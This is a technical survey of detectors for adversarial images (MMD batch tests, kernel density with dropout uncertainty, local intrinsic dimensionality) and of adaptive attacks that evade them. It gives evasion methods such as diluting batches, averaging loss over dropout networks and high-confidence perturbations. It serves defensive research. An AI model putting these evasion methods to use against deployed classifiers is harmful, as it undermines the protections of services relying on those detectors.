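They also object that earlier users never tuned the bandwidth. They choose $\beta$ and both bandwidths by gradient ascent on the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, because this ratio largely determines the test's power when batches are large. Images used for tuning can't be reused for testing, so in most experiments they fit the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images and test it on others.

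Finally, they point out that shuffling is valid only for independent images, but an attacker may make several adversarial images from one photograph. Such batches scored up to 14% higher than clean ones on a measure of dependence. So they replace the shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights, each correlated with the one before.

This last point can't explain the failures of 2017, because dependence makes a test reject too often and the old test rejected too rarely. The repair also seems to do little, because at the chosen setting the weights are nearly independent, with a correlation of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, between successive weights. The gain must come mostly from the kernel and its tuning.

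On CIFAR-10, with batches of 500 images and pixel changes of up to 8/255, the new test, SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD), had the highest power of the seven tests compared against all six attacks. It wrongly rejected 5.3% of clean batches on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack, which helps a defender who doesn't know which network the attacker targeted.

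This doesn't show that SAMMD would have caught the images of 2017. The smallest per-pixel limit Gao and colleagues used, 6/255, still allows an $L_2$ distortion of 1.3 on CIFAR-10, and their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack works within such a limit instead of looking for the smallest change. The original attack's $L_2$ distortion averaged 0.17.

They also tried to evade their own test. Because SAMMD fits its kernel to each incoming batch, they reason that an attacker can't know the kernel in advance and can only attack a version with fixed settings. Images optimised both to lower the test statistic and to raise the classification loss did not evade SAMMD, and only 61.34% of them still fooled the classifier, compared with 89.08% of images optimised only to lower the statistic. An attack that also aims to fool the classifier should do so at least as often, so the optimisation was probably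 working badly. A determined attacker could also imitate the fitting step.

### USAD: comparing spread instead of averages

SAMMD needs large batches. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 4/255 and measured its power at 83% with 50 images and 29% with 10. They think the weakness comes from the MMD statistic itself. MMD compares the average positions of two groups in the space defined by the kernel, and in their measurements adversarial batches often had nearly the same MMD as clean ones, even though their features were visibly more spread out.

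Their first statistic, variance discrepancy, measures that spread directly. With a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features $f(x)$, the spread of a group is

$$V = 1 - E[k(f(x),f(x'))]$$

which is close to 0 for a tight cluster and grows as the images become less alike. The statistic is the squared difference between the two groups' spreads. It ignores where the groups are. In the six-pixel example the spreads are equal, so the variance discrepancy is zero although the batches have no grey level in common.

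The other statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures how much a classifier's features vary when an image is slightly perturbed. Zhou and colleagues make 200 copies of each image, add random noise of about one grey level to each copy, run the classifier on the copies and compute the covariance matrix of the features. They then apply the MMD formula to these matrices instead of the images. They expect the features of adversarial images to vary more because such images tend to lie near a decision boundary.

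USAD combines the two statistics, weighting them by their covariance on clean data so that overlapping evidence doesn't count twice. A permutation test sets the threshold. The table shows the share of batches rejected on CIFAR-10, again for pixel changes of up to 4/255. In the "adaptive" columns, the attacker targets the statistic in the same row.

| Test | 10 images | 50 images | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, adaptive | 50 images, only 10 adversarial |
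|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 83% | – | – | 5% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 49% | 100% | 39% | 91% | 7% |
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 19% | 61% | 78% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 35% |

Against static attacks, variance discrepancy provides all of the test's detection power, and adding the other statistic weakens the test on mixed batches. Combining the two helps only when the attacker knows about the test.

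Zhou and colleagues also tested changes nearly as small as those made by the 2017 attack. With pixel changes of up to 1/255, an $L_2$ distortion of at most 0.22, USAD rejected 30% of batches of 50 images made with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At 2/255 it rejected all of them. But when they limited the $L_2$ distortion directly, to about 0.19, USAD rejected nearly every AutoAttack batch, so the size of the change alone doesn't determine whether a batch is rejected. How far the attack pushes an image past the decision boundary may matter more, and the 2017 attack stopped at the boundary.

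Given the classifier $f$ and the statistic $T$, the white-box attacker looks for changes $\zeta_i$ to the images $x_i$ with labels $c_i$ that solve

$$\max_{\zeta}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\zeta_i),c_i\big) - T\big(\{x_i\},\{x_i+\zeta_i\}\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\zeta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first term raises the classification loss, and the second lowers the statistic used to detect the batch. USAD's 82% on ten images was against a mild attack. The attack ran for five steps of $\epsilon/5$, so a pixel could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. The formula also has no constant to balance its two terms, so the classification loss, which has no upper limit, can easily outweigh the variance discrepancy, which can't exceed 1. A longer attack with a tuned balance might well do better against all three statistics.

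### Deciding about a single image

A batch test gives one result for the whole batch, so a defender who rejects a batch of 50 containing ten adversarial images also rejects 40 clean ones. Grosse and colleagues tried their kernel test and some simple outlier rules on single images, but most of these did not work well on high-dimensional data. They instead trained the classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. Density estimates, covered next, apply a similar kernel to one image at a time.

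Zhou and colleagues show how to split their statistics into a contribution from each image, so that a defender can inspect the most suspicious images first. However, the 5% limit on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole, and each image's contribution depends on the other images in the batch.

An attacker can also avoid detection by mixing adversarial images with ordinary ones. If a fraction $a$ of the incoming images is adversarial, the squared MMD is $a^2$ times what it would be if all of them were. With one adversarial image in five, it is 25 times smaller, and the defender needs roughly 25 times as many images to detect the attack. This is why SAMMD rejects only 5% of the mixed batches in the table, no more than it would reject if they were clean. An attacker who needs only one wrong label can send one adversarial image among hundreds of ordinary ones.

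Batch tests suit defenders who can act on a group of images. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing a sliding window of recent queries and, when the test flags a window, slowing down the sender or running a detector that needs more computation. Gao and colleagues consider a company that buys labelled images and wants to know which annotators to trust. Either defender has to expect false alarms. A service that tests 1,000 clean batches a day at the 5% level will get about 50, and a change of camera could set off many more if the reference images came from the old one.

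## Kernel density and dropout uncertainty in the last hidden layer

A kernel can also score one image at a time by comparing it with a fixed set of training images. Feinman and colleagues built a detector that makes this comparison using activations in the classifier's last hidden layer, just before the logits, rather than pixels. Their second score measures how much the classifier's predictions vary when dropout randomly disables hidden units.

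### Leaving the manifold

Their reasoning starts from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel values. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values look like static. The few that look like a truck form one part of the surface, and moving along it turns the truck or changes its colour. Each class has its own part, called a submanifold.

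Moving an image along the manifold can change what it really shows. An adversarial change doesn't alter what people see in the picture, so Feinman and colleagues assume that it pushes the image off the manifold. The image can then end up in one of three positions relative to the class it is mistaken for:

- **Far from the wrong class.** The image has crossed the decision boundary, but no real members of that class are nearby. Its density is low, so a density score should catch it.
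- **Near the wrong class and near the boundary.** The density may look normal. But a small disturbance to the network can flip the label, so an uncertainty score should catch it.
- **Near the wrong class and far from the boundary.** The image sits in a pocket where the classifier is confidently wrong. Feinman and colleagues expected this case to be very hard to detect.

The argument that adversarial images lie off the manifold applies to pixel space, but the detector measures density in feature space. A network can give very different images nearly the same activations, so an image can lie off the manifold of trucks and still have the activations of an ordinary truck. An attacker can search for such an image.

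### Computing the density

Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer for image $x$, $t$ the label the classifier gives it, and $X_t$ the training images of class $t$. The density is the average Gaussian similarity between the image and those training images:

$$\hat K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The detector rejects the image if this number is too low. Feinman and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because they expected deep layers to flatten the manifold, which makes distances between images more meaningful. They print the formula once as an average and once as a sum. The average is safer if classes differ in size, because a sum gives every image in a large class a higher density. (Carlini and Wagner print it without the minus sign, which would make density grow with distance.)

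Suppose the layer has a single unit, and three training images of class $t$ have activations 0, 1 and 2. With a bandwidth $\sigma$ of 1, an image at 1 has a density of $(e^{-1} + 1 + e^{-1})/3 = 0.579$, and an image at 4 has a density of $(e^{-16} + e^{-9} + e^{-4})/3 = 0.006$. A detector that rejects images with a density below 0.1 would accept the first image and reject the second.

The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the density is a row of narrow spikes. A clean image at 0.5, halfway between two training images, has a density of about $10^{-11}$, while an outlier at 2.2, outside the range of the training data, has a density of 0.006. Any threshold that rejects the outlier would also reject the clean image. With $\sigma = 1$, the clean image correctly has the higher density, 0.554 compared with 0.402 for the outlier.

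With $\sigma = 10$, the densities at 1 and 4 are 0.993 and 0.909, so the score barely separates the two images. At very large bandwidths, the density is roughly 1 minus the average squared distance divided by $\sigma^2$, which ranks images by their distance from the class average. If a class forms two separate clusters, the empty space between them gets the highest density.

Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most likely, which requires no adversarial images. Ma and colleagues instead chose the bandwidth with the best average AUC over five attacks, which was 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. Tuning on attacks tends to inflate the score, because a real defender may not have examples of the attack. The bandwidths also span a fifteenfold range, so a value that works for one network and dataset is no guide to the next.

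To check the idea, Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the basic iterative method. At each step they computed the density under the original class and under the wrong class the digit ended up in. The first fell and the second rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. The score therefore works only if the attack stops before the image gets close to the wrong class's training data.

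### Computing the uncertainty

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally, all units are active after training, but Feinman and colleagues keep dropout on. They run the image through the network 50 times, each time switching off each unit in the affected layers with probability one half.

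The score has a Bayesian justification. In a Bayesian model, uncertainty about a new input is the disagreement among all the functions that fit the training data. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown that training with dropout approximates such a model, so the disagreement among the 50 runs approximates its uncertainty. Two points equally far from the training data can differ greatly in uncertainty, so the score can provide information that a density estimate misses.

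If $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities from run $i$, and there are $T$ runs, the uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|p_i\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i\Big\|_2^2$$

Dropout uncertainty is the variance of each class's probability across the runs, added up over the classes. Suppose there are two classes and two runs, which give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The squared lengths of these vectors are 0.82 and 0.50, with an average of 0.66. The average prediction is (0.7, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.58. The uncertainty is the difference, 0.08. If both runs had given (0.7, 0.3), the average prediction would be the same, but the uncertainty would be zero.

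So the score measures how much the runs disagree, not how evenly the probabilities are split. Smith and Gal (2018) explain why this is useful in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. A sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should get split probabilities on every run, so it has high entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is, even though nobody has tampered with it. They show that the variance approximates mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual runs. In the example above, mutual information is 0.10 for the runs that disagree and 0 for the runs that agree, although the entropy of the average prediction is 0.61 in both cases.

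They tested the distinction on blends of two digits. Blending the pixels directly produced images unlike any digit, and the mutual information rose to a clear peak. Blending inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, produced plausible but ambiguous digits. The entropy rose for these digits, while the mutual information stayed roughly constant.

### The original results

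Feinman and colleagues join the two scores with logistic regression. After rescaling the uncertainty $u$ and the density $d$ to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they estimate

$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1u + w_2d)}}$$

Feinman et al. describe the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. The two scores are, but the weights $w$ are fitted on images from the same attacks used for testing.

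Each adversarial image starts from a clean image that the classifier labelled correctly, and is paired with a noisy copy of that clean image. For the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods, the copy has Gaussian noise with the same average $L_2$ size as the adversarial perturbation. For the saliency-map attack and the $L_0$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the copy has as many pixels changed as the attack changed, but they are chosen at random and set to black or white. The noisy copies and the clean images both count as negatives.

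Over all attacks together, the AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, then, a random clean or noisy image looks more suspicious than a random adversarial one about one time in seven. The breakdown for CIFAR-10 compares each adversarial image with its own original:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Density fell | Uncertainty rose | AUC, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 70.1% | 74.7% | 72.2% |
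| BIM-A, stops at the boundary | 76.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| BIM-B, runs far past it | 98.8% | 4.0% | 95.4% |
| Saliency map | 91.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 92.4% | 92.9% | 92.2% |

The fast gradient sign method was the weakest attack here and the hardest to detect. Its images had more than five times the $L_2$ distortion of BIM-A images, but the detector's AUC on them was nine points lower.

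Feinman and colleagues found that combining the density and uncertainty scores worked better than using either alone, and took this as evidence that the two detect different images. Ma and colleagues used the same kind of detector as a baseline and found a small gain on CIFAR-10. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, density and uncertainty each had an AUC of 91.4% alone and 93.8% together. Against the fast gradient sign method and BIM-A, adding density to uncertainty made no difference or lowered the AUC slightly.

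### When the attack runs far past the boundary

The table shows that when the iterative attack ran well past the boundary, only 4.0% of CIFAR-10 images had higher uncertainty than their originals. The detector still caught most of the adversarial images because nearly all had lower density than their originals, but the uncertainty score wrongly suggested that most were normal.

Ma and colleagues give the likely reason. If the attack pushes an image far enough, the network still predicts the wrong class when dropout turns off half of the units, so the runs agree even more closely than they do on a clean image.

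If the wrong class has an average probability of 99% over the dropout runs, the squared length of the average prediction is at least 0.98. No single prediction has a squared length above 1, so the formula gives an uncertainty of at most 0.02. Carlini and Wagner used 0.02 as their threshold on MNIST, so their detector would accept every such image. Smith and Gal make the same point about mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. An attack that makes the classifier confident under dropout therefore keeps both measures low, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

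A defender who has seen such attacks can reverse the rule and reject images with too little uncertainty. When Ma and colleagues trained the uncertainty detector on BIM-B images from CIFAR-10, its AUC on BIM-B was 97.3%. When they trained it on fast gradient sign images, its AUC on BIM-B was only 2.65%. The score still separated BIM-B images from the others equally well, but the detector ranked them in reverse order.

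Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) found the same reversal in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They combined kernel density with the classifier's highest class probability, a simpler measure of confidence that doesn't use dropout. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, a type of deep convolutional network, the detector's AUC on the basic iterative method was 96.8% after training on that attack and 3.1% after training on the fast gradient sign method. Including kernel density didn't prevent the reversal. A single threshold on uncertainty can't catch both kinds of attack. Rejecting images with either very high or very low uncertainty might, but it would also reject the clean images that the classifier labels with the most confidence.

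Smith and Gal also found, without running an attack, regions where a dropout network is confident about meaningless images. They trained an autoencoder that represents each MNIST digit with two numbers, then mapped the dropout network's uncertainty across this two-dimensional space. The uncertainty was reasonable near the training digits, but farther out the map had holes, where the autoencoder produced images that didn't look like digits and the network still classified them with high confidence. It classified one of these images as a 2. They attribute the holes to dropout sampling only networks close to the one found by training. A small ensemble of separately trained dropout networks removed some of the holes.

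The attacks used photographs of cats and dogs and targeted a network with dropout switched on. At the smaller of two attack sizes, mutual information had an AUC of 73% on the basic iterative method, 66% on a stronger variant with momentum and 56% on the one-step gradient method. Entropy had AUCs of 7%, 5% and 43%, so by that measure the classifier was usually more certain about adversarial images than about clean ones. Mutual information was the only usable measure tested, but even its best AUC of 73% is far too low for a working detector.

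### Attacking the density score

Carlini and Wagner began with a static attack. Kernel density detected their adversarial images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the images they came from. They tried no further attack on CIFAR-10 because the static one already evaded the detector.

For MNIST they built an adaptive attack by adding a penalty for low density to their usual objective:

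$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \max(-\log \hat K(x') - \epsilon,\,0)\big)$$

The attack sets $\epsilon$ to the median of $-\log \hat K$ over the training images. The penalty is zero only when the adversarial image's estimated density is at least the median for training images, so the attack aims well inside the range of normal scores. The logarithm matters because raw densities can differ by many powers of ten.

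The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial image, which the detector usually rejects. It then starts from that image and follows the gradient of the full objective. Using two phases lets the attacker choose one value of $c$ to get the wrong label and another to evade the detector. To save time, Carlini and Wagner computed the density from 100 random training images instead of all of them.

The attack worked, but the average $L_2$ distortion it needed rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.81 with it. At 3.81, people start to notice that something is wrong with the digit, so the detector gives some protection on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner think this is because the detector amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on learned features, and similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

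Keeping the training data secret doesn't help much. In another test, the defender computed densities from 95% of the training images and the attacker used the other 5%, but the attack still succeeded at the same distortion. Two samples of the same digits produce similar densities, so the attacker only needs to know roughly where the data lies.

### Attacking the dropout score

Dropout did better than density against static attacks. On MNIST, it caught 96% of images from the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean images, and it caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner images, a rare exception to the pattern of detectors working better on digits. Carlini and Wagner give no false positive rate for the 75% and 95% figures. They used 30 runs per image and found that the number hardly matters above 20.

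Their first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class. Its logit was the largest ordinary logit multiplied by $1 + U(x) - \tau$, where $U(x)$ is the uncertainty and $\tau$ is the detector's threshold. If the largest ordinary logit is 10, the uncertainty is 0.12 and the threshold is 0.02, the extra class has a logit of 11 and the image is classified as adversarial. An image assigned to an ordinary class therefore passes the detector, and the standard attack can search for such an image.

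The search mostly failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images, because the loss was badly scaled. The uncertainty comes from probabilities and the rest of the objective from logits, so no single constant $c$ suited both. An evaluator who stopped there might have reported the result as robustness.

Their second attempt leaves $U$ out altogether. They draw $K$ copies of the network, each with its own fixed set of missing units, and average the usual loss over them:

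$$\ell'(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

Here $Z_j$ denotes the logits of copy $j$. If every copy assigns the target label, a new random copy probably will too, and the uncertainty is low when the copies' outputs agree closely. The attack is designed to produce this confident agreement, which BIM-B produced by accident. It fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

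Evading the dropout defence raised the average distortion from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which people still can't see. Carlini and Wagner call 3.68 the largest distortion required by any defence they tested, but this is probably a slip, because they report 3.81 for kernel density and elsewhere in the paper call it the most effective defence on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, dropout was the hardest of the ten defences to evade.

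They attribute the extra difficulty to the need for images that transfer between networks. An image that fools a network with random units missing has to fool many slightly different networks, which is close to fooling a network the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, images that transfer need about four times as much distortion as images made for one known network. The dropout detector therefore makes a fully informed attacker work almost as hard as one without access to the model. It adds little difficulty for the attacker without access. On MNIST, images made on a network trained on different data fooled the defended network 90% of the time, and 98% after the average distortion rose by another 15%, to 4.23.

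Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work. Their view fits the relative results, but on CIFAR-10 invisible changes to an image still evade the dropout defence nearly every time.

Carlini and Wagner attacked kernel density and dropout uncertainty separately, whereas Feinman and colleagues recommend using them together. An attacker could add the density penalty to the averaged loss. The two don't obviously conflict, since both push an image to look like an ordinary member of the wrong class. It is not known how much distortion this would take on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, density added nothing to detection with Carlini and Wagner's classifier.

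### Why density works on some CIFAR-10 classifiers

Feinman et al. and Carlini and Wagner report contradictory static results for density on CIFAR-10, even though both compared the density of each adversarial image with that of its original.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Classifier accuracy | Carlini-Wagner attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | 82.6% | $L_0$ | density fell for 92.4% of images |
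| Ma and colleagues | 84.6% | "Opt" | AUC 91.4%, density alone |
| Carlini and Wagner | 91.5% | $L_2$, targeted | density rose for 80% of images |
| Lee and colleagues, ResNet | 93.7% | $L_2$, untargeted | AUC 55.9%, density and class probability |
| Lee and colleagues, DenseNet | 95.2% | $L_2$, untargeted | AUC 58.7%, density and class probability |

Kernel density seems to work well on the two weaker classifiers and to be nearly useless on the three stronger ones. Lee and colleagues computed it with the code that Ma and colleagues had published, so a programming difference probably doesn't explain the difference between their results. Targeting doesn't explain the split between weaker and stronger classifiers either, because density failed against both targeted and untargeted attacks.

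The size of the change probably matters too. In Feinman and colleagues' test, the $L_0$ attack had an average $L_2$ distortion of 2.70, against about 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack. A larger change can move the activations farther from all training data. Size can't be the only factor, though, because BIM-A images had an average distortion of only 0.48, and on the weaker classifier their density still fell 76% of the time.

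In Ma and colleagues' tests, density alone detected high-confidence adversarial images better than low-confidence ones, although one might expect an image deep inside the wrong class to look denser. Its AUC was 98.7% on BIM-B, which runs for a fixed number of steps, but only 68.4% on BIM-A, which stops as soon as the label changes. Attacks like BIM-B apparently overshoot the training data. There is no reason to expect this of BIM-A, or of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the closest adversarial image.

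A poorly chosen bandwidth could also explain some of the failures. Carlini and Wagner don't report theirs, and the one-unit example shows how a bad choice can put images in the wrong order. But Lee and colleagues tuned their settings and still got AUCs near 56% and 59%, so poor tuning is unlikely to account for all the failures.

The network itself therefore seems the best explanation, and the size of the change the second best. Running one attack with fixed settings against a weak and a strong classifier would separate the two explanations, but none of these papers does so. Until someone does, anyone who wants to use density has to test it on the classifier they intend to protect, with an attack that minimises distortion.

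A defender can also train the network to suit the detector. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) does this with a training loss called reverse cross-entropy, which is meant to gather clean images on low-dimensional manifolds in the last hidden layer. The region that the density detector accepts can then be much thinner, so a white-box attacker has to aim more precisely and change the image more. The paper claims that the loss and the detector together defend effectively against white-box attacks. However, the mechanism it describes only increases the distortion an attacker needs, as the ordinary density score already did on MNIST.

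## Local intrinsic dimensionality from nearest-neighbour distances

A kernel density score depends on the distances to the training images and on a chosen bandwidth, which sets how close an image must be to count as near. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) also uses distances to neighbouring images, but only the ratios between them, so it needs no bandwidth. Ma and colleagues proposed it in 2018 to characterise adversarial images, and a detector based on it beat kernel density and dropout uncertainty on every attack they tried. Two other teams found serious weaknesses in it the same year.

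### Dimension as a rate of growth

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In $m$ dimensions the factor is $2^m$, so two radii and two volumes are enough to work out the dimension:

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

For the disc this gives $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$.

A set of images has no volume, so LID uses the share of images within a given distance. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random clean image lies within distance $r$ of the image $x$. The dimension at radius $r$ is the growth in $F$ for a very small increase in the radius:

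$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

The LID of $x$ is the limit of this expression as $r$ shrinks to zero. If the images around $x$ fill an $m$-dimensional surface evenly, then $F(r) = c\,r^m$ for small $r$, and the formula gives $m$. The constant $c$, which reflects how densely the images are packed, cancels.

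Nobody knows $F$ for real images, so the detector estimates LID from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If an image has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of the ratios to the farthest distance are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, so the estimate is 1.69. If the distances are instead 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average logarithm is −0.118 and the estimate is 8.47. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but the second estimate is higher because all four neighbours lie between distances 3 and 4 instead of being spread evenly from 1 to 4. Such similar distances are typical of high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

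Four neighbours are too few for a good estimate. In the first case, the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the distance, so the dimension is 1. Twenty neighbours at distances 1 to 20 would give an estimate of 1.14.

### What density misses

Both images have four neighbours within a distance of 4, so a density score that counts neighbours within that radius is the same for both. Their average distances differ, at 2.5 and 3.575. But shrinking the second set of distances by 30%, to 2.1, 2.45, 2.66 and 2.8, lowers its average to 2.5 as well and leaves its LID at 8.47. Ma and colleagues give an example of two points that each have 50 neighbours nearby, with the same average distance to them and the same kernel density of 0.92, but estimated LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

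Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have higher local intrinsic dimensionality than clean ones. Clean images lie on a surface of fairly low dimension, but an attack can change every pixel, so it can move an image off that surface in a huge number of directions. The adversarial image then lies close to several surfaces at once. Its neighbours therefore come from more than one surface and together span more dimensions than any single one does.

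The estimate can also rise when the data has no extra dimensions at all. Take clean data spread evenly along a straight line and a point at height $h$ above it. The part of the line within distance $r$ of the point has length $2\sqrt{r^2-h^2}$, so

$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \frac{r^2}{r^2-h^2}$$

This is 1.33 at $r = 2h$ and 5.8 at $r = 1.1h$, although the line has only one dimension. A high estimate may therefore mean only that the image is far from the clean data relative to the spacing between its neighbours. That could still be useful for detection, but it suggests that an attack that moves an image's activations in among those of clean images will give it an ordinary LID.

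### From distances to a detector

Ma and colleagues train the detector in four steps:

1. Divide clean images into minibatches of 100.
2. Make an adversarial copy of each image with one attack, and a noisy copy with a random change of about the same size.
3. Run all three versions through the classifier. At each layer, find the $k$ clean images in the minibatch whose activations are nearest, and estimate the LID from their distances.
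4. Train a logistic regression on the estimates, with the adversarial copies as positives and the clean and noisy images as negatives.

Ma and colleagues count 26 layers in the CIFAR-10 classifier, including the input and the final softmax, so the detector describes each image with 26 numbers. It compares each new image with a minibatch of clean training images. They used $k = 20$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and $k = 30$ on SVHN. They chose both $k$ and the density bandwidth for the best average AUC over all five attacks, but the AUC changed less with $k$ than with the bandwidth.

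Small minibatches reduce computation, but they make the estimate hardly local, whereas local intrinsic dimensionality is defined in the limit as the radius shrinks to zero. A random batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so about half of an image's 20 nearest neighbours must come from other classes. Ma and colleagues accept the noisier estimate because the detector needs only a gap between adversarial and other images. The best AUC rose when they used batches of 1,000.

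### Results against density and uncertainty

The table compares LID with the detector that combines kernel density and dropout uncertainty. All figures are AUCs, and each detector was trained on the attack it was tested on.

| Attack | MNIST, combined | MNIST, LID | CIFAR-10, combined | CIFAR-10, LID | SVHN, combined | SVHN, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 82.43% | 96.89% | 70.40% | 82.38% | 86.86% | 97.61% |
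| BIM-A | 99.20% | 99.60% | 81.33% | 82.51% | 83.63% | 87.55% |
| BIM-B | 98.81% | 99.83% | 98.90% | 99.78% | 99.52% | 99.72% |
| Saliency map | 90.12% | 92.24% | 88.91% | 95.87% | 93.19% | 95.07% |
| Optimisation (Carlini-Wagner) | 95.35% | 99.24% | 93.77% | 98.94% | 90.66% | 97.60% |

LID outperforms the other detectors in every comparison, though not always by the "large margins" that Ma and colleagues claim. On BIM-A images from CIFAR-10, its AUC is less than one point higher than that of uncertainty alone. Its biggest gains are against the fast gradient sign method, though its AUC for that attack on CIFAR-10 is only 82.38%.

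On CIFAR-10, the size of the change to an image doesn't explain how easily each attack was detected. The fast gradient sign images had an average $L_2$ distortion of 2.74 and were the hardest to detect, while the optimisation attack's images had an average distortion of 0.37 and were among the easiest. BIM-A's distortion was close to the optimisation attack's, at 0.48, but its AUC was 16 points lower.

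A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so Ma and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 detectors on the fast gradient sign method alone and tested them on the other attacks. LID's AUC was 82.30% on BIM-A, 91.61% on BIM-B, 89.93% on the saliency-map attack and 93.32% on the optimisation attack. LID did not show the reversal that made dropout uncertainty fail on BIM-B. But its lead over kernel density on the optimisation attack fell from 7.6 points to 2.1, so most of that lead came from training on that attack.

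### An adaptive attack that failed for the wrong reason

Ma and colleagues then attacked their own detector, with full knowledge of it, by adding an LID penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + \alpha\big(\ell(x') + \ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))\big)$$

The penalty used the LID at the layer just before the softmax, and the attack searched for the constant $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 1,000,000. They tried it on 1,000 images per dataset. Against a detector that used only that layer, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. It failed every time against a detector that used all layers, but this test was not fully adaptive because the penalty covered only one layer. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective doesn't make detection harder.

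In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took the attack's failure rate as a warning that the attack was getting stuck. This attack has no limit on distortion, so an attacker could turn a picture of a truck into an actual photograph of a cat. The detector accepts nearly all clean photographs, so a solution exists for almost every image, even when the attack fails to find one.

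They traced the problem to gradient masking caused by the neighbours. The LID formula's gradient treats the current $k$ neighbours as fixed, but these neighbours change as the image moves.

The earlier example shows how this misleads the search. Suppose the image with neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 has a fifth at 4.1. The attacker can lower the LID by moving away from the farthest neighbour. If that distance grew from 4 to 5 and nothing else changed, the LID would fall from 8.47 to 3.50. But once the distance passes 4.1, the fifth image replaces the fourth as a neighbour, so the LID falls only to 7.32. Each step therefore lowers the LID much less than the gradient indicates, because the detector looks up the neighbours again. Athalye and colleagues found that images made this way either were still classified correctly or still set off the detector.

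### High-confidence images

Athalye and colleagues defeated the detector with a static attack, so they didn't need to repair the LID penalty. They made high-confidence adversarial images against the classifier alone, changing no pixel by more than 0.015, or about four grey levels. The classifier's accuracy on these images was 2%. The detector classified 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified test images, so its true positive rate was 3% at a false positive rate of 2%. They tested Ma and colleagues' detector, trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack, and another that they had trained on the fast gradient sign method.

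Their summary table gives a different figure, 5% accuracy at a limit of 0.031. A larger limit should not raise accuracy, but the table may count a detected image as a failed attack. If 98% of the images fool the classifier and 97% of those pass the detector, the attack succeeds on 95%, which would leave the 5% in the table.

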